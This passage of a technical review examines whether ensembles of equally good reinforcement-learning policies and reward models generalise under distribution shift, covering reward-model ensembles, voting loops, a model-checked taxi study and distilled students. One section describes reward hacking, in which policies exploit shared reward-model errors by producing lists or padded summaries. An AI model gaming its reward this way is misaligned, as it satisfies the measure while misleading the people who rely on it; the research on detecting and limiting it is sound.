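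These figures are for language models answering questions and don't apply directly to policies in a maze. But the language models came from different developers and learned from different data, while policies that differ only in their seed share an architecture, a training algorithm and a training environment. In CoinRun, agents trained from different seeds generally ran past the coin, so an agent acting on their vote would have run past it too.

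### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Reward models provide more direct evidence about seeds. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better, so that it can score a language model's answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model, which is the policy, to earn high scores. As the policy's answers become less like the ones people judged, the reward model's inputs undergo a distribution shift. The policy can then exploit the reward model's errors, which is a form of reward hacking.

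Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a network five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and network size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on new human judgements. On the task of summarising Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

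Eisenstein and colleagues then combined models in groups of five and used the average score to pick the best of several candidate summaries. A larger reward model compared each chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same language model. It rated the chosen summary higher 90 per cent of the time when the five models had different pretraining seeds, 87.3 per cent when they differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3 per cent when a typical single model made the choice.

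The larger reward model was trained on the same human judgements as the ensemble members and could share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with a separate language model as the judge. Ensembles again beat single models. The advantage of different pretraining seeds was significant for summaries but not for a general assistant's answers. Models with different pretraining seeds were also trained on different samples of the pretraining text, so the advantage may come partly from the data.

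Some forms of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble. Only about 8 per cent of the assistant answers that people had judged were lists, but after reinforcement learning the share was roughly 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. All the members scored these features highly, so averaging the scores did not discourage them.

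Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The shift in this experiment is also unusually demanding because training steers the policy towards any errors the members still share, which a change in friction or lighting wouldn't do.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computing resources such ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that give one shared network several output layers, add small trainable modules to it, average the weights of several reward models, or route each input to specialised parts of one network. Members built on one pretrained network lack the differences in pretraining that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

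### A loop that every member can leave

In sequential tasks, a majority vote can fail even if every policy in the ensemble would succeed alone. Suppose three states, X1, X2 and X3, form a loop. In each state the agent can leave and earn 1 point, or continue to the next state. Policy 1 leaves at X1, policy 2 at X2 and policy 3 at X3, and each continues everywhere else. Wherever it starts, each policy leaves by its third move. But in every state two of the three policies vote to continue, so the ensemble never leaves and earns nothing.

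This example limits a claim in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015). The ensemble's members learn the same task with different reward functions. Each member receives an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a rough guess of how promising a state is. Extra rewards of this form don't change which policies are optimal, and Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that a vote among the members also preserves the optimal policies.

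Without discounting or a time penalty, the conclusion is false in the loop. All three policies are optimal because each collects the full point, but following their vote collects nothing. With discounting, leaving at once is the only optimal choice, so fully trained policies would all vote for it and the conclusion would hold.

In practice, training usually stops a little short of the optimum. With $\gamma=0.99$, each of the three policies earns at least $0.99^2\approx0.98$ from any state in the loop, which is within 2 per cent of the best possible return. The vote still earns nothing. Each decision to continue gives up only 0.01 points, but the discounted losses add up to the whole reward:

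$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^t\times0.01=1.$$

Voting did work in experiments by Harutyunyan and colleagues, where the ensemble did at least as well as the member with the best heuristic. The experiments tested learning speed on two standard tasks, one of which was getting an underpowered car up a hill, and involved no distribution shift. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried rank voting, in which each member gives $n-1$ points to its favourite of $n$ actions, $n-2$ to the next, and so on down to zero. They found no significant difference from majority voting. With two actions, the rules are identical, so rank voting can't break the loop either.

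Voting among equal-return policies can create such a loop even in the training environment. Behaviourally identical policies avoid this there because they all follow the same route, so their vote does too. Once a distribution shift takes them outside the states they share, however, their vote can also create a loop.

The ensemble can avoid the loop by choosing one member at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. Its expected return is then the average of its members' returns, which rules out total failure in the loop, but no member corrects another. An ensemble that picks a new member at every step has a one-in-three chance of leaving the loop each time, so it gets out in three steps on average.

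### Steering between two good answers

When actions are continuous, averaging them can also fail even if every member's action would succeed. Suppose a small robot is driving towards an obstacle 2 metres wide and 5 metres ahead. To miss it, the robot must turn more than about 11 degrees left or right. Three members of an ensemble choose 20 degrees left and two choose 20 degrees right, so each would miss the obstacle. The average is 4 degrees left, so the robot hits it. The median is 20 degrees left, the same as the majority's choice.

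Averaging works much better when there is a single right answer and the members' answers scatter around it. If the correct angle is 20 degrees left and five members have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 2.2 degrees. Averaging is therefore safer when the members disagree about how far to turn than when they disagree about which way to go.

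### When the shift is too small to matter

If the environment changes only slightly, equally good models may stay about equally good, in which case the choice among them matters little. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for predictive models in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They use "Rashomon set" in a sense close to Breiman's, to mean all models whose expected loss is within some margin of the best.

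The theorem assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the inputs change in frequency while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. It measures the size of the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(D(x)/D'(x))$ over inputs $x$ from the training distribution $D$, where $D'$ is the test distribution. If

$$\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,D')\leq\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8},$$

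then every model within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best on $D$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on $D'$.

Pinsker's inequality implies that, under this condition, the probability of any event differs by at most $\varepsilon/4$ between the two distributions, so the expected loss of any model changes by at most $\varepsilon/4$. In the worst case, a good model whose loss was $\varepsilon/2$ higher than its best rival's gets worse by $\varepsilon/4$ and the rival improves by $\varepsilon/4$, so the gap grows to $\varepsilon$.

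The permitted shift is very small. With $\varepsilon=0.04$, the divergence can be at most 0.0002. If half of the training images show night scenes, their share in the test can rise only to about 51 per cent. If the test adds a new kind of image to the old mix, the new kind can make up at most 0.02 per cent of the test images. This limit is stricter than necessary, since a direct calculation for new images would allow 1 per cent. Hsu and colleagues caution that a harder test distribution may lower every model's accuracy, although under their condition the expected loss can't rise by more than $\varepsilon/4$.

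The theorem limits how much the choice among good models matters, but not how much a vote can gain, because an ensemble may be better than any single model in the set. Hsu and colleagues also use an inequality that does limit this gain, for shifts of any size. The error rates of two classifiers can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. If a vote differs from one of its members on 3 per cent of inputs, its error rate can therefore be at most 3 percentage points lower than that member's.

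The argument so far concerns prediction, where a classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. In control, a policy's action helps determine the next state. On the slippery floor described earlier, one slip at M1 leads policy A back into the corridor and policy B into a dead end. The argument extends to control if one compares whole episodes, with returns between 0 and 1, instead of single inputs. But the divergences of the steps add up, so in a 50-step task the average divergence per step can be at most a fiftieth of the permitted total. Weltevrede and colleagues instead prove a bound for ensembles of distilled policies.

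### What to compare an ensemble with

The benefit of an ensemble depends on whether it is compared with its average member or its best one. Kohli's panel of nine language models scored about 4.5 percentage points higher than its average member but only 0.2 points higher than its best. On a second set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 77.7 per cent, below the best model's 84.2 per cent.

When policies perform equally well in training, the natural baseline for their ensemble is the average performance of its members, because that is what a researcher can expect from picking one without further tests. Finding the best member requires data from the changed environment.

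An ensemble also uses more computation than one of its members, so a fair test should include a single larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* Earlier work had shown that a single network's accuracy on the ordinary test set closely predicts its accuracy on a shifted one. A method has "effective robustness" only if it does better on the shifted set than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

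Abe and colleagues compared ensembles of four networks with 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 78 trained on ImageNet. The ensembles were more accurate than their members on shifted images, but only about as accurate as single networks that did equally well on unshifted images. This was also true of ensembles that mixed architectures.

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four networks with a single network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better) of about 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. Ensembling and widening the network also tended to help on the same images, with a correlation of 0.76 between their gains across the new set.

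Averaging is safer for predictions than for policies. The Brier score of an averaged prediction equals the average score of the members minus the variance among their predictions, so the ensemble can't do worse than its average member. An averaged policy can earn a lower return than its average member, as it does in the loop.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, later gave a theoretical explanation. They studied random-feature models, which are simplified neural networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. If each member has more features than there are training examples, and training doesn't penalize large weights, the average of infinitely many members makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. A finite ensemble of $M$ models with $D$ features each behaves much like a single model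 with $MD$ features. Because the predictions themselves agree, the result also holds for shifted inputs.

Neither study shows that ensembles are useless. Abe and colleagues still regard them as a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. Dern and colleagues' theory covers averages of models that learn from the same examples, but reinforcement learning agents with different seeds usually collect different experience. Distilled copies trained on one fixed dataset fit the theory's assumptions more closely.

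## What happened when policies verified as identical in training were combined?

The most direct evidence comes from a simulated taxi. Gross and colleagues trained 100 neural networks to copy one expert driver, verified that 82 of them behaved identically in training, and combined five of these into an ensemble. They then tested the ensemble on longer tasks, with more passengers to carry than in training. With one or two extra passengers, a majority vote of the five did better than the average member. But one of the five did at least as well as the vote on every task.

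### One expert and 100 copies

The taxi moves on a grid, picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations. It has six actions: one move in each of four directions, "pick up" and "drop". A state consists of ten numbers: two coordinates each for the taxi, the passenger's location and the destination, plus the fuel level, whether a passenger is on board, the number of jobs completed, and a flag called "done". The first passenger's location and destination are fixed, while those of later passengers are chosen at random from four places. An episode ends when the taxi has completed a set number of jobs or runs out of fuel.

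Gross and colleagues trained the 100 networks by behavioural cloning, not reinforcement learning. They first used Storm, a model checker that can also calculate an optimal policy, to find the policy most likely to complete five jobs in a model of the environment. They recorded this expert policy's action in every state of the five-job environment, including states it would never visit, and trained each network on this record with a different seed.

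The copies were imperfect even with such a complete record, and 18 of the 100 could not reliably complete five jobs.

The researchers built and compared the Markov chains induced by the policies to find out which policies behaved identically. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) had introduced software for this purpose, also called COOL-MC, that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm.

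Grouping the 100 policies by identical behaviour gave ten classes. The largest contained the 82 policies that completed five jobs with probability 1. The other nine ranged from policies that never completed five jobs to policies that did so for only some of the possible passengers.

The 82 policies may visit only a small part of the environment. In an earlier two-job version of the taxi task, Gross, Jansen and colleagues trained a policy whose chain contained 252 of 8,576 states, or about 3 per cent.

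Finally, Gross and colleagues looked for differences inside the 82 networks. For each network, they calculated saliency scores, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. They combined the scores over all recorded states and ranked the ten inputs from most to least important.

The published rankings cover only the 21 policies that shared a ranking with at least one other policy. These 21 have nine different rankings between them. The other 61 policies must each have had a unique ranking, which makes 70 different rankings among 82 policies that behaved identically.

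The 21 published rankings differ only in detail. The "done" flag always comes first, the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates take the next three places in varying order, and whether a passenger is on board comes fifth. The job counter is always sixth, seventh or eighth. Any difference in order, even a swap of two neighbouring inputs, is enough for two policies to belong to the same Rashomon set.

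### From five jobs to ten

Gross and colleagues took a Rashomon set of five policies and increased the number of jobs the taxi had to complete. The table gives the exact probability of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
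| Member 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive policy (best case) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal policy for the new task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the task grows from five jobs to seven, two of the five policies never succeed and one always does, even though no test in the five-job environment could have told the five apart.

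Gross and colleagues conclude that the vote outperforms a randomly selected member, but it does so only for six and seven jobs. There the vote always succeeds, while the five members' mean success rate is 87.5 per cent for six jobs and 42.3 per cent for seven. For eight jobs, the vote never succeeds, but member 2 succeeds in 23 per cent of episodes, so the mean is 4.6 per cent. For nine and ten jobs, neither the vote nor any member ever succeeds.

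Member 2 matches the vote everywhere except at eight jobs, where it does better. A researcher with a model of the longer task could find this member by checking the five policies one at a time. Gross and colleagues argue that the ensemble saves this work, but the work may be small, since Gross, Jansen and colleagues needed under five seconds on a laptop to build and check the chain of a two-job taxi policy. The vote is most useful to someone who has no model of the new task and so can't tell which member is best.

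The columns are also less independent than they look, because the networks receive the number of jobs completed but not the number required. A taxi that must complete ten jobs therefore drives exactly like one that must complete six until the sixth job is over. In effect, the table shows how many jobs each policy completes in one long episode before it fails. Member 5, for example, completes the seventh job in 94 per cent of episodes and never completes an eighth.

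The seventh job is the best evidence that voting can help. Three of the five members usually or always fail it, yet the ensemble always completes it. One bad decision, such as driving away from the gas station with too little fuel, can ruin an episode. The three members probably make their bad decisions in different states, where the others can outvote them.

By the eighth job, the vote fails no matter which passengers appear. Gross and colleagues don't report whether the taxi runs out of fuel or drives around forever. Driving forever is possible in this environment. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) describes an attack that falsified the "done" flag in a taxi policy's input. With probability 0.19, the taxi then kept driving with a passenger on board, without finishing the job or running out of fuel. A vote can create such a loop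 even when no member would alone. Five members choosing among six actions can also split two, two and one, and Gross and colleagues give no rule for breaking such ties in their ensemble.

All of these numbers come from a single ensemble, and Gross and colleagues don't explain how they chose its members. Taking one policy for each of the 70 rankings would allow about 12 million sets of five. The probabilities are exact for these five policies, but another set might do much better or worse. The researchers already had 82 suitable policies, so they could easily have repeated the test with many random sets.

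### The job counter as the source of the shift

The longer task changes only one setting of the model, the number of jobs. *MC PIA*, the manual for one version of COOL-MC, lists this number as a constant that the user sets separately from the size of the fuel tank. The map, the four passenger locations and the possible fuel levels can all stay the same.

The published model sizes suggest that they did. The two-job version with a ten-unit tank has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, while the full model in the newer study has 72,064 states and 335,544 transitions. The differences in states and in transitions are both divisible by eight, as expected if the larger model covers ten jobs and each of the eight extra jobs adds an identical block of 7,936 states.

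If so, the job counter is the only input that takes new values. In training, the taxi had to act only when it had completed between zero and four jobs, but the counter rises from 5 during the sixth job to 9 during the tenth. By the same arithmetic, more than half of the states in the ten-job version have a count that the taxi never had to act on in training.

The members' mistakes must all come after the fifth passenger gets out, because until then the networks receive the same inputs as in training and so take the same route. That route does not leave the taxi stranded at the end of the fifth job, since the permissive policy, whose members all take it, can still complete every remaining job with probability 1.

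The expert needed to complete only five jobs and gained nothing by saving fuel for a sixth, so Storm may have chosen different actions in states that differed only in the number of jobs left. Networks that copied those choices would learn to use the job counter, but the record contains no example of how to act at a count of 7.

There is some evidence that taxi policies do rely on the job counter. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) studied a policy trained in a similar taxi environment. Its method links neurons whose activity is correlated and ranks them by their position in the resulting network. When the task was to complete two jobs, the passenger's destination and the job counter ranked as the most important inputs. Cutting the connections from these inputs reduced the probability of success from 1 to 0.25. However,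 the researchers cut both at once, and a taxi without the destination input would often fail even with the counter intact.

If the counter is the problem, there may be a simpler remedy than an ensemble. COOL-MC can replace one value of an input with another before the network receives it. In an example by Gross, Jansen and colleagues, a taxi policy treats all fuel levels from 6 to 10 as level 6. The same function could hold the counter at 3 whenever the taxi had completed more than three jobs. The network would then receive only inputs in its training record, and a single policy might complete all ten jobs. It might still fail, because the copies are imperfect outside the states the researchers verified. Gross and colleagues don't report such a test, which would have shown how much an ensemble adds when the counter stays within its training range.

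### What the permissive policy achieved

The ones in the permissive policy's row are the highest success probabilities that any way of choosing among the five members' actions could achieve, not the success rates of an actual agent. Storm calculated them from a complete model of the new task, which a taxi with only the five networks doesn't have.

Gross and colleagues don't report the lowest probability, but the table puts an upper limit on it. Always following member 3 is one way to choose among the allowed actions, so the lowest probability is at most 0.5 for six jobs. For seven or more jobs it is 0, because at least one member always fails. They also don't report the probability for choosing among the allowed actions at random, which lies between the lowest and the highest.

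The best case for six and seven jobs also follows from the table, because member 2 always succeeds there and following it is one of the available choices. The calculation adds information only for eight, nine and ten jobs, where no member does better than 0.23. For these tasks, at least one member proposed a workable action in every state that Storm's best plan passed through, though no single member did so throughout. The members' proposals were enough to complete ten jobs, but the majority vote did not select the right ones.

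A permissive policy that allowed all six actions everywhere would also have a best case of 1, because the optimal policy would be among its choices. Gross and colleagues write that the permissive ensemble outperformed both the individual policies and the vote, but this compares a planner that has information about the new task with agents that don't. With the same information and enough memory, Storm can calculate an optimal policy without any of the five networks, and that policy also succeeds every time.

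*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, an earlier paper that used permissive policies, focused more on the worst case. It considered an attacker who could change a taxi's fuel reading by up to two units. The permissive policy allowed every action that the network might take under such readings. The taxi never ran out of fuel with a passenger on board when there was no attack, but it was certain to do so in the worst case under attack.

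### A smaller model to search

The permissive policy has the separate benefit of reducing the work of planning. The model it induces has 6,209 states and 12,149 transitions, about 9 per cent and 4 per cent of those in the full model, and still contains an optimal solution.

Storm can confirm this without building the full model, because no policy can succeed with a probability above 1. The method cannot certify that a plan is optimal if its probability of success is below 1. If the highest probability had been 0.8, a researcher could not have known whether the task was that hard or whether the five members had left out a necessary action.

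The full taxi model is so small that the saving makes little practical difference. In experiments by Gross, Jansen and colleagues, Storm ran out of memory on a laptop only with a collision-avoidance task of about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions. Following a single trained policy reduced the model to 1 million states and 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also notes that its model of intensive-care decisions is small enough to check directly, and that following a policy is an advantage in larger environments.

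COOL-MC uses less memory but takes longer, because it has to query the network for an action in every state it reaches. In the collision-avoidance task, building the chain took 3,106 seconds and checking it took 226. A permissive policy made from five networks needs five queries per state. No one has yet shown that five networks are enough to keep an optimal solution in a model too large for Storm, where the method would be most useful.

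### Do the attributions predict which policy lasts?

Gross and colleagues present the results as evidence that the internal differences between the policies have practical consequences, and suggest that behaviour under shift could help to judge the quality of explanations. The rankings are little help in predicting which policy will keep working under shift. If the job counter was the only input with new values, those values were enough to make all five members fail, even though the counter comes no higher than sixth in any of the 21 published rankings.

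Three of the five labels in the results, those of members 1, 4 and 5, also appear in the published rankings. If they refer to the same networks, members 4 and 5 rank the ten inputs identically except for the order of the taxi's two coordinates. Yet member 5 completes seven jobs with probability 0.94 and member 4 with probability 0.176. Member 1 ranks the counter one place higher than both. It lasts longer than member 4 on the sixth job but not as long on the seventh.

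This is unsurprising because saliency scores measure the effect of a small change in an input, averaged over the states in the training record. The shift pushes the counter well past its training values, into states outside that record. A network may respond weakly to the counter between 0 and 4 but strongly at 7.

The "done" flag's top rank shows another limit. If the flag changes only when an episode ends, as its name suggests, it has the same value every time the taxi chooses an action. Its high rank would then mean that the network would act differently if the flag changed, even though the flag can't have made the taxi's actions differ from one step to the next.

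Ranking inputs also discards the size of their scores. A tiny change in the weights can swap two inputs with nearly equal scores, while an input can become far more influential without moving up in the ranking. Ten inputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so it is unsurprising that retraining a network usually changes the order.

Explanations also disagree outside reinforcement learning. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues trained sets of gradient-boosted decision trees and graph neural networks to predict actions in autonomous driving. Explanations of the same predictions differed greatly between models with similar accuracy. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) compared explanations across several datasets and attribution methods, and found that the results depended on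 how they tuned the models and which metric they chose. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that two policies may look identical under one metric and different under another. Which policies belong to a Rashomon set defined by attributions therefore depends partly on how the attributions are measured.

Removing an input and checking the policy again would be a more direct test. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, did this with several trained networks. When they cut all the connections from one coordinate of the passenger's location, a taxi policy still completed two jobs with probability 1. In a collision-avoidance task, cutting the connections from an agent's own horizontal position reduced the agent's probability of staying safe from 0.68 to 0.25.

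Cutting an input's connections has the same effect as fixing the input at zero. Doing this to the job counter in each of the 82 taxi policies would show which of them need the counter to complete five jobs. A policy that doesn't need it could run with the counter cut, and its inputs for the sixth passenger would then be much like those for the fifth. This test would therefore give a prediction about the longer tasks, which the saliency rankings can't.

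### The missing control group

Gross and colleagues exclude policies with matching attributions from the same ensemble, which implies that differences in attribution matter, but they didn't test this by building an ensemble from policies with the same ranking. Their published rankings include three groups of three such policies, and each group could form a small control ensemble. If these ensembles did as well on six and seven jobs as ensembles of three policies with different rankings, choosing members by attribution would add nothing, and training with different seeds would be enough. Other researchers have used explanations to select ensemble members, though not from policies verified as identical.

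The comparison also did not include a single larger network, the control that Abe and colleagues used for image classifiers. A larger network trained on the same taxi record might also have lasted for seven jobs.

Behavioural cloning isolated the effect of the seed, but it makes the taxi policies unlike most agents trained by reinforcement learning. The taxi networks were trained on an expert's action for every state of the five-job environment, including those the taxi was unlikely to reach. A reinforcement learning agent learns mainly from the states it visits, so two such agents could differ in many more states, including some only slightly off their usual route. There would be more mistakes for a vote to correct, but the members might also be less likely to choose the right action.

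For agents that collect their own experience, Gross and colleagues suggest training one network and pruning it in several ways that leave its behaviour in training unchanged. The resulting policies would share most of their weights and probably many of their mistakes, so an ensemble of them might offer less protection than the five taxi policies, which started from different random weights.

In a technical report from December 2025, Gross and colleagues tested their ensemble only on longer tasks in one taxi environment. Changing the job counter is also an unusually simple shift, since it alters one input by a known amount and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. COOL-MC would make it easy to test other shifts. Gross, Jansen and colleagues had already evaluated two taxi policies with fuel tanks of different sizes, which changes how far the taxi can drive as well as the network's input.

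## Does an ensemble of copies distilled from one agent generalise better than the agent?

An ensemble of distilled copies can generalise better than the original agent, at least in a small grid world. Weltevrede and colleagues trained an agent to find a goal in a set of four rooms, distilled it into ten new networks and averaged their outputs. The ensemble reached the goal in more of the unfamiliar levels than the agent did, although the copies received no rewards. The size of the gain depended on the number of copies and the range of states in the distillation data.

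Distilled students are easier to compare than agents from separate training runs. All the students of one teacher have the same architecture and learn to match the same outputs on the same recorded states, so only the random seed varies. If they all match the teacher closely on those states, any difference between them in a new level comes from how each network extrapolates.

The taxi copies shared this design, but they were tested on the same map with only a longer task, whereas Weltevrede and colleagues tested their students on new levels. Weltevrede and colleagues measured the students' returns but did not compare the Markov chains that the students' policies induce. Their students are therefore equal-return policies, and close copies of one another on the recorded states, but nobody has verified that they behave identically.

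### A bound on the loss in new levels

The theory covers tasks in which the relevant test states are training states transformed by a symmetry such as rotation. The example is a simulated robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow, whose hand has to reach a target. During training, the shoulder is at one of four points on a circle around the target, 90 degrees apart. In the test, it can be anywhere on the circle. The actions are torques at the two joints, so the right torques don't depend on where on the circle the shoulder is, and a policy that learned to ignore rotation would succeed everywhere on it.

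For such tasks, Weltevrede and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\hat\pi}\leq\frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_{\hat\pi})\right)}\left(\kappa\,\bar C_\Theta+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,\bar C_\Sigma(\epsilon)\right).$$

- $J^{\pi^*}$ and $J^{\hat\pi}$ are the expected returns of the optimal policy and of the ensemble in the test levels, so the left side is the return that the ensemble loses.
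- $\kappa$ measures the gaps in the training data. It is the distance from the worst-covered rotation to the nearest one in training.
- $\bar C_\Theta$ reflects how strongly the networks' average output reacts to such a gap. It depends on the architecture and the data.
- $N$ is the number of students.
- $\bar C_\Sigma(\epsilon)$ reflects how widely individual students scatter in the test states. It depends on the architecture, the data, the distribution of initial weights and the confidence level $\epsilon$.
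- The fraction in front converts errors in the action into lost return. $L_R$ and $L_T$ limit how fast the reward and the next state can change with the current state and action, $L_{\hat\pi}$ limits how fast the ensemble's action can change with the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The proof starts from an infinitely large ensemble. Its average action matches the teacher's in every training state, and a rotation away from the training positions changes that average by at most $\kappa$ times a constant. A real ensemble is a random sample of $N$ members from the infinite one, so its average differs from the infinite ensemble's by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The proof then applies an existing theorem that converts action errors in the states the optimal policy visits into a loss of return.

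Adding students reduces only the part of the bound that contains $N$. If $\kappa\bar C_\Theta$ is 0.3 and $\bar C_\Sigma$ is 0.5, the sum in brackets is 0.8 for one student, 0.46 for ten and 0.35 for 100, and it stays above 0.3 however many students are added. As with majority voting, errors that the members share remain. Here they come from gaps in the data, and only better coverage reduces them.

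Wider coverage shrinks $\kappa$, but it also changes the constant that multiplies $\kappa$. One factor in that constant grows with the square root of the number of training states. Going from four shoulder positions to eight roughly halves $\kappa$ and multiplies this factor by about 1.4, so their product falls by about 28 per cent. Another factor depends on how the training states relate to one another, and the proof doesn't limit how that factor changes. The theorem is therefore weaker support for the advice to widen coverage than the formula makes it appear.

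### Assumptions behind the bound

The theorem assumes that the test states follow the symmetry exactly and that the training data contain every state the teacher visits in the training levels. The teacher must be optimal there, though it may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere.

Each student must also be infinitely wide. In that limit, the students' outputs in any given state follow a bell curve around a single value. They can't form two separate clusters, like the networks that steered left and right around an obstacle, so averaging their actions is safe, though this isn't guaranteed for finite networks.

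The theorem assumes that the rewards, transitions and policies are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the input causes at most a proportionally small change in the output. This rules out a reward that jumps when the hand touches the target, as well as many collisions with walls. The condition $\gamma L_T(1+L_{\hat\pi})<1$ is even stricter. If $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_T=1$, then $L_{\hat\pi}$ must be below about 0.01, so the action hardly depends on the state.

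Even where the assumptions hold, the bound can be too loose to be informative. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L_R=1$ and $L_T=L_{\hat\pi}=0.5$, the fraction multiplying the action error is about 388, so an action error of 0.3 gives a bound of about 116 on the loss. But if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee a higher return, and treat the theorem as a source of advice to test by experiment.

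The proof also has a small gap. It bounds the sampling error separately in each state, each with probability $1-\epsilon$, and then averages over states as if all the bounds held at once. An extra argument can close the gap, because the expected sampling error also shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, but the constant might change.

The theorem compares the ensemble with the optimal policy and gives no bound on the teacher's performance in the test, so it can't show that the students will outperform their teacher.

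### More networks or more positions for the robot arm

In the arm experiment, most of the return comes from a reward of 1 for reaching the target, and the rest comes from smaller rewards for bringing the hand closer. Each student had three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, which is far from infinitely wide, and the ensemble averaged the students' torques. The table gives mean returns over 20 seeds. The values of $\kappa$ follow from the distance between two rotations $\alpha$ degrees apart, which is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$.

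| Students | Shoulder positions in training | $\kappa$ | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Training return is almost the same in every row, so it doesn't predict the differences in test return. Using more students and training on more positions both improved test return, but doubling the number of positions helped more than multiplying the number of students by 100. A single student trained on four positions fell 0.39 short of the optimal return of about 1.17. Using a hundred students reduced this shortfall to 0.19, while training one student on eight positions reduced it to 0.06.

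The comparison favours coverage in one respect, because the four additional positions are new training levels in which the teacher has to demonstrate the right actions. Someone with a fixed set of levels can't add new ones but can always train more students.

The gain from 10 students to 100 was 0.12, larger than the 0.08 gain from 1 to 10. If the loss followed the $1/\sqrt N$ curve, the later gain would be only about a third of the earlier one. Chance may explain part of the discrepancy, because each mean has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. The actual loss also doesn't have to follow the curve, which describes only its upper bound.

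The large variation among the large ensembles is harder to explain. The standard deviation of the test return was 0.13 for ensembles of 100 and 0.11 for single networks, although averaging 100 networks should remove most of the effect of their initial weights. The all-or-nothing reward may be one reason, because it can turn a slight difference in torque into a large difference in return.

If the returns of single students follow a normal distribution, their spread implies that the best of 100 students would typically earn about 1.06, more than the whole ensemble's 0.98. However, only tests in the new positions would identify that student.

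This experiment can't show students outperforming their teacher. The teacher was a fixed sequence that the researchers wrote by hand, with one pair of torques for the first 12 steps and another pair afterwards. It works equally well from any shoulder position, so the teacher would also have earned about 1.17 in the test.

### Wider data from the same levels

A second version of the arm task shows how to widen coverage without new levels. The arm now also began in different poses, and each training run had four levels, each combining one shoulder position with one random pose. Weltevrede and colleagues distilled single students on three datasets:

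- The teacher's movements in the four training levels gave a test return of 0.39.
- Adding 12 starts, which repeated each pose at the other three shoulder positions, in line with the theory, raised it to 0.48.
- Adding 12 starts with random poses instead raised it to 0.49.

Random starts worked as well as starts chosen to complete the symmetry. More varied data seems to help even without the symmetry that the proof requires, which matters because most tasks have no known symmetry. The researchers cite one explanation from work on data augmentation, which is that varied data makes it harder for a network to rely on misleading correlations. Policy confounding is one source of such correlations.

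All three test returns were still less than half of the training returns, which were between 1.11 and 1.20. The teacher had also, unusually, trained on the full range of positions and poses, including those in the test, so it could label every added start well. An agent trained only on the four training levels might have labelled unfamiliar poses less well.

In *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2025), training an agent on more states improved generalisation but could make what it learned less accurate. Adding states during distillation can't affect the teacher's learning, because the teacher has already finished training and its outputs are fixed.

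### Ten students in Four Rooms

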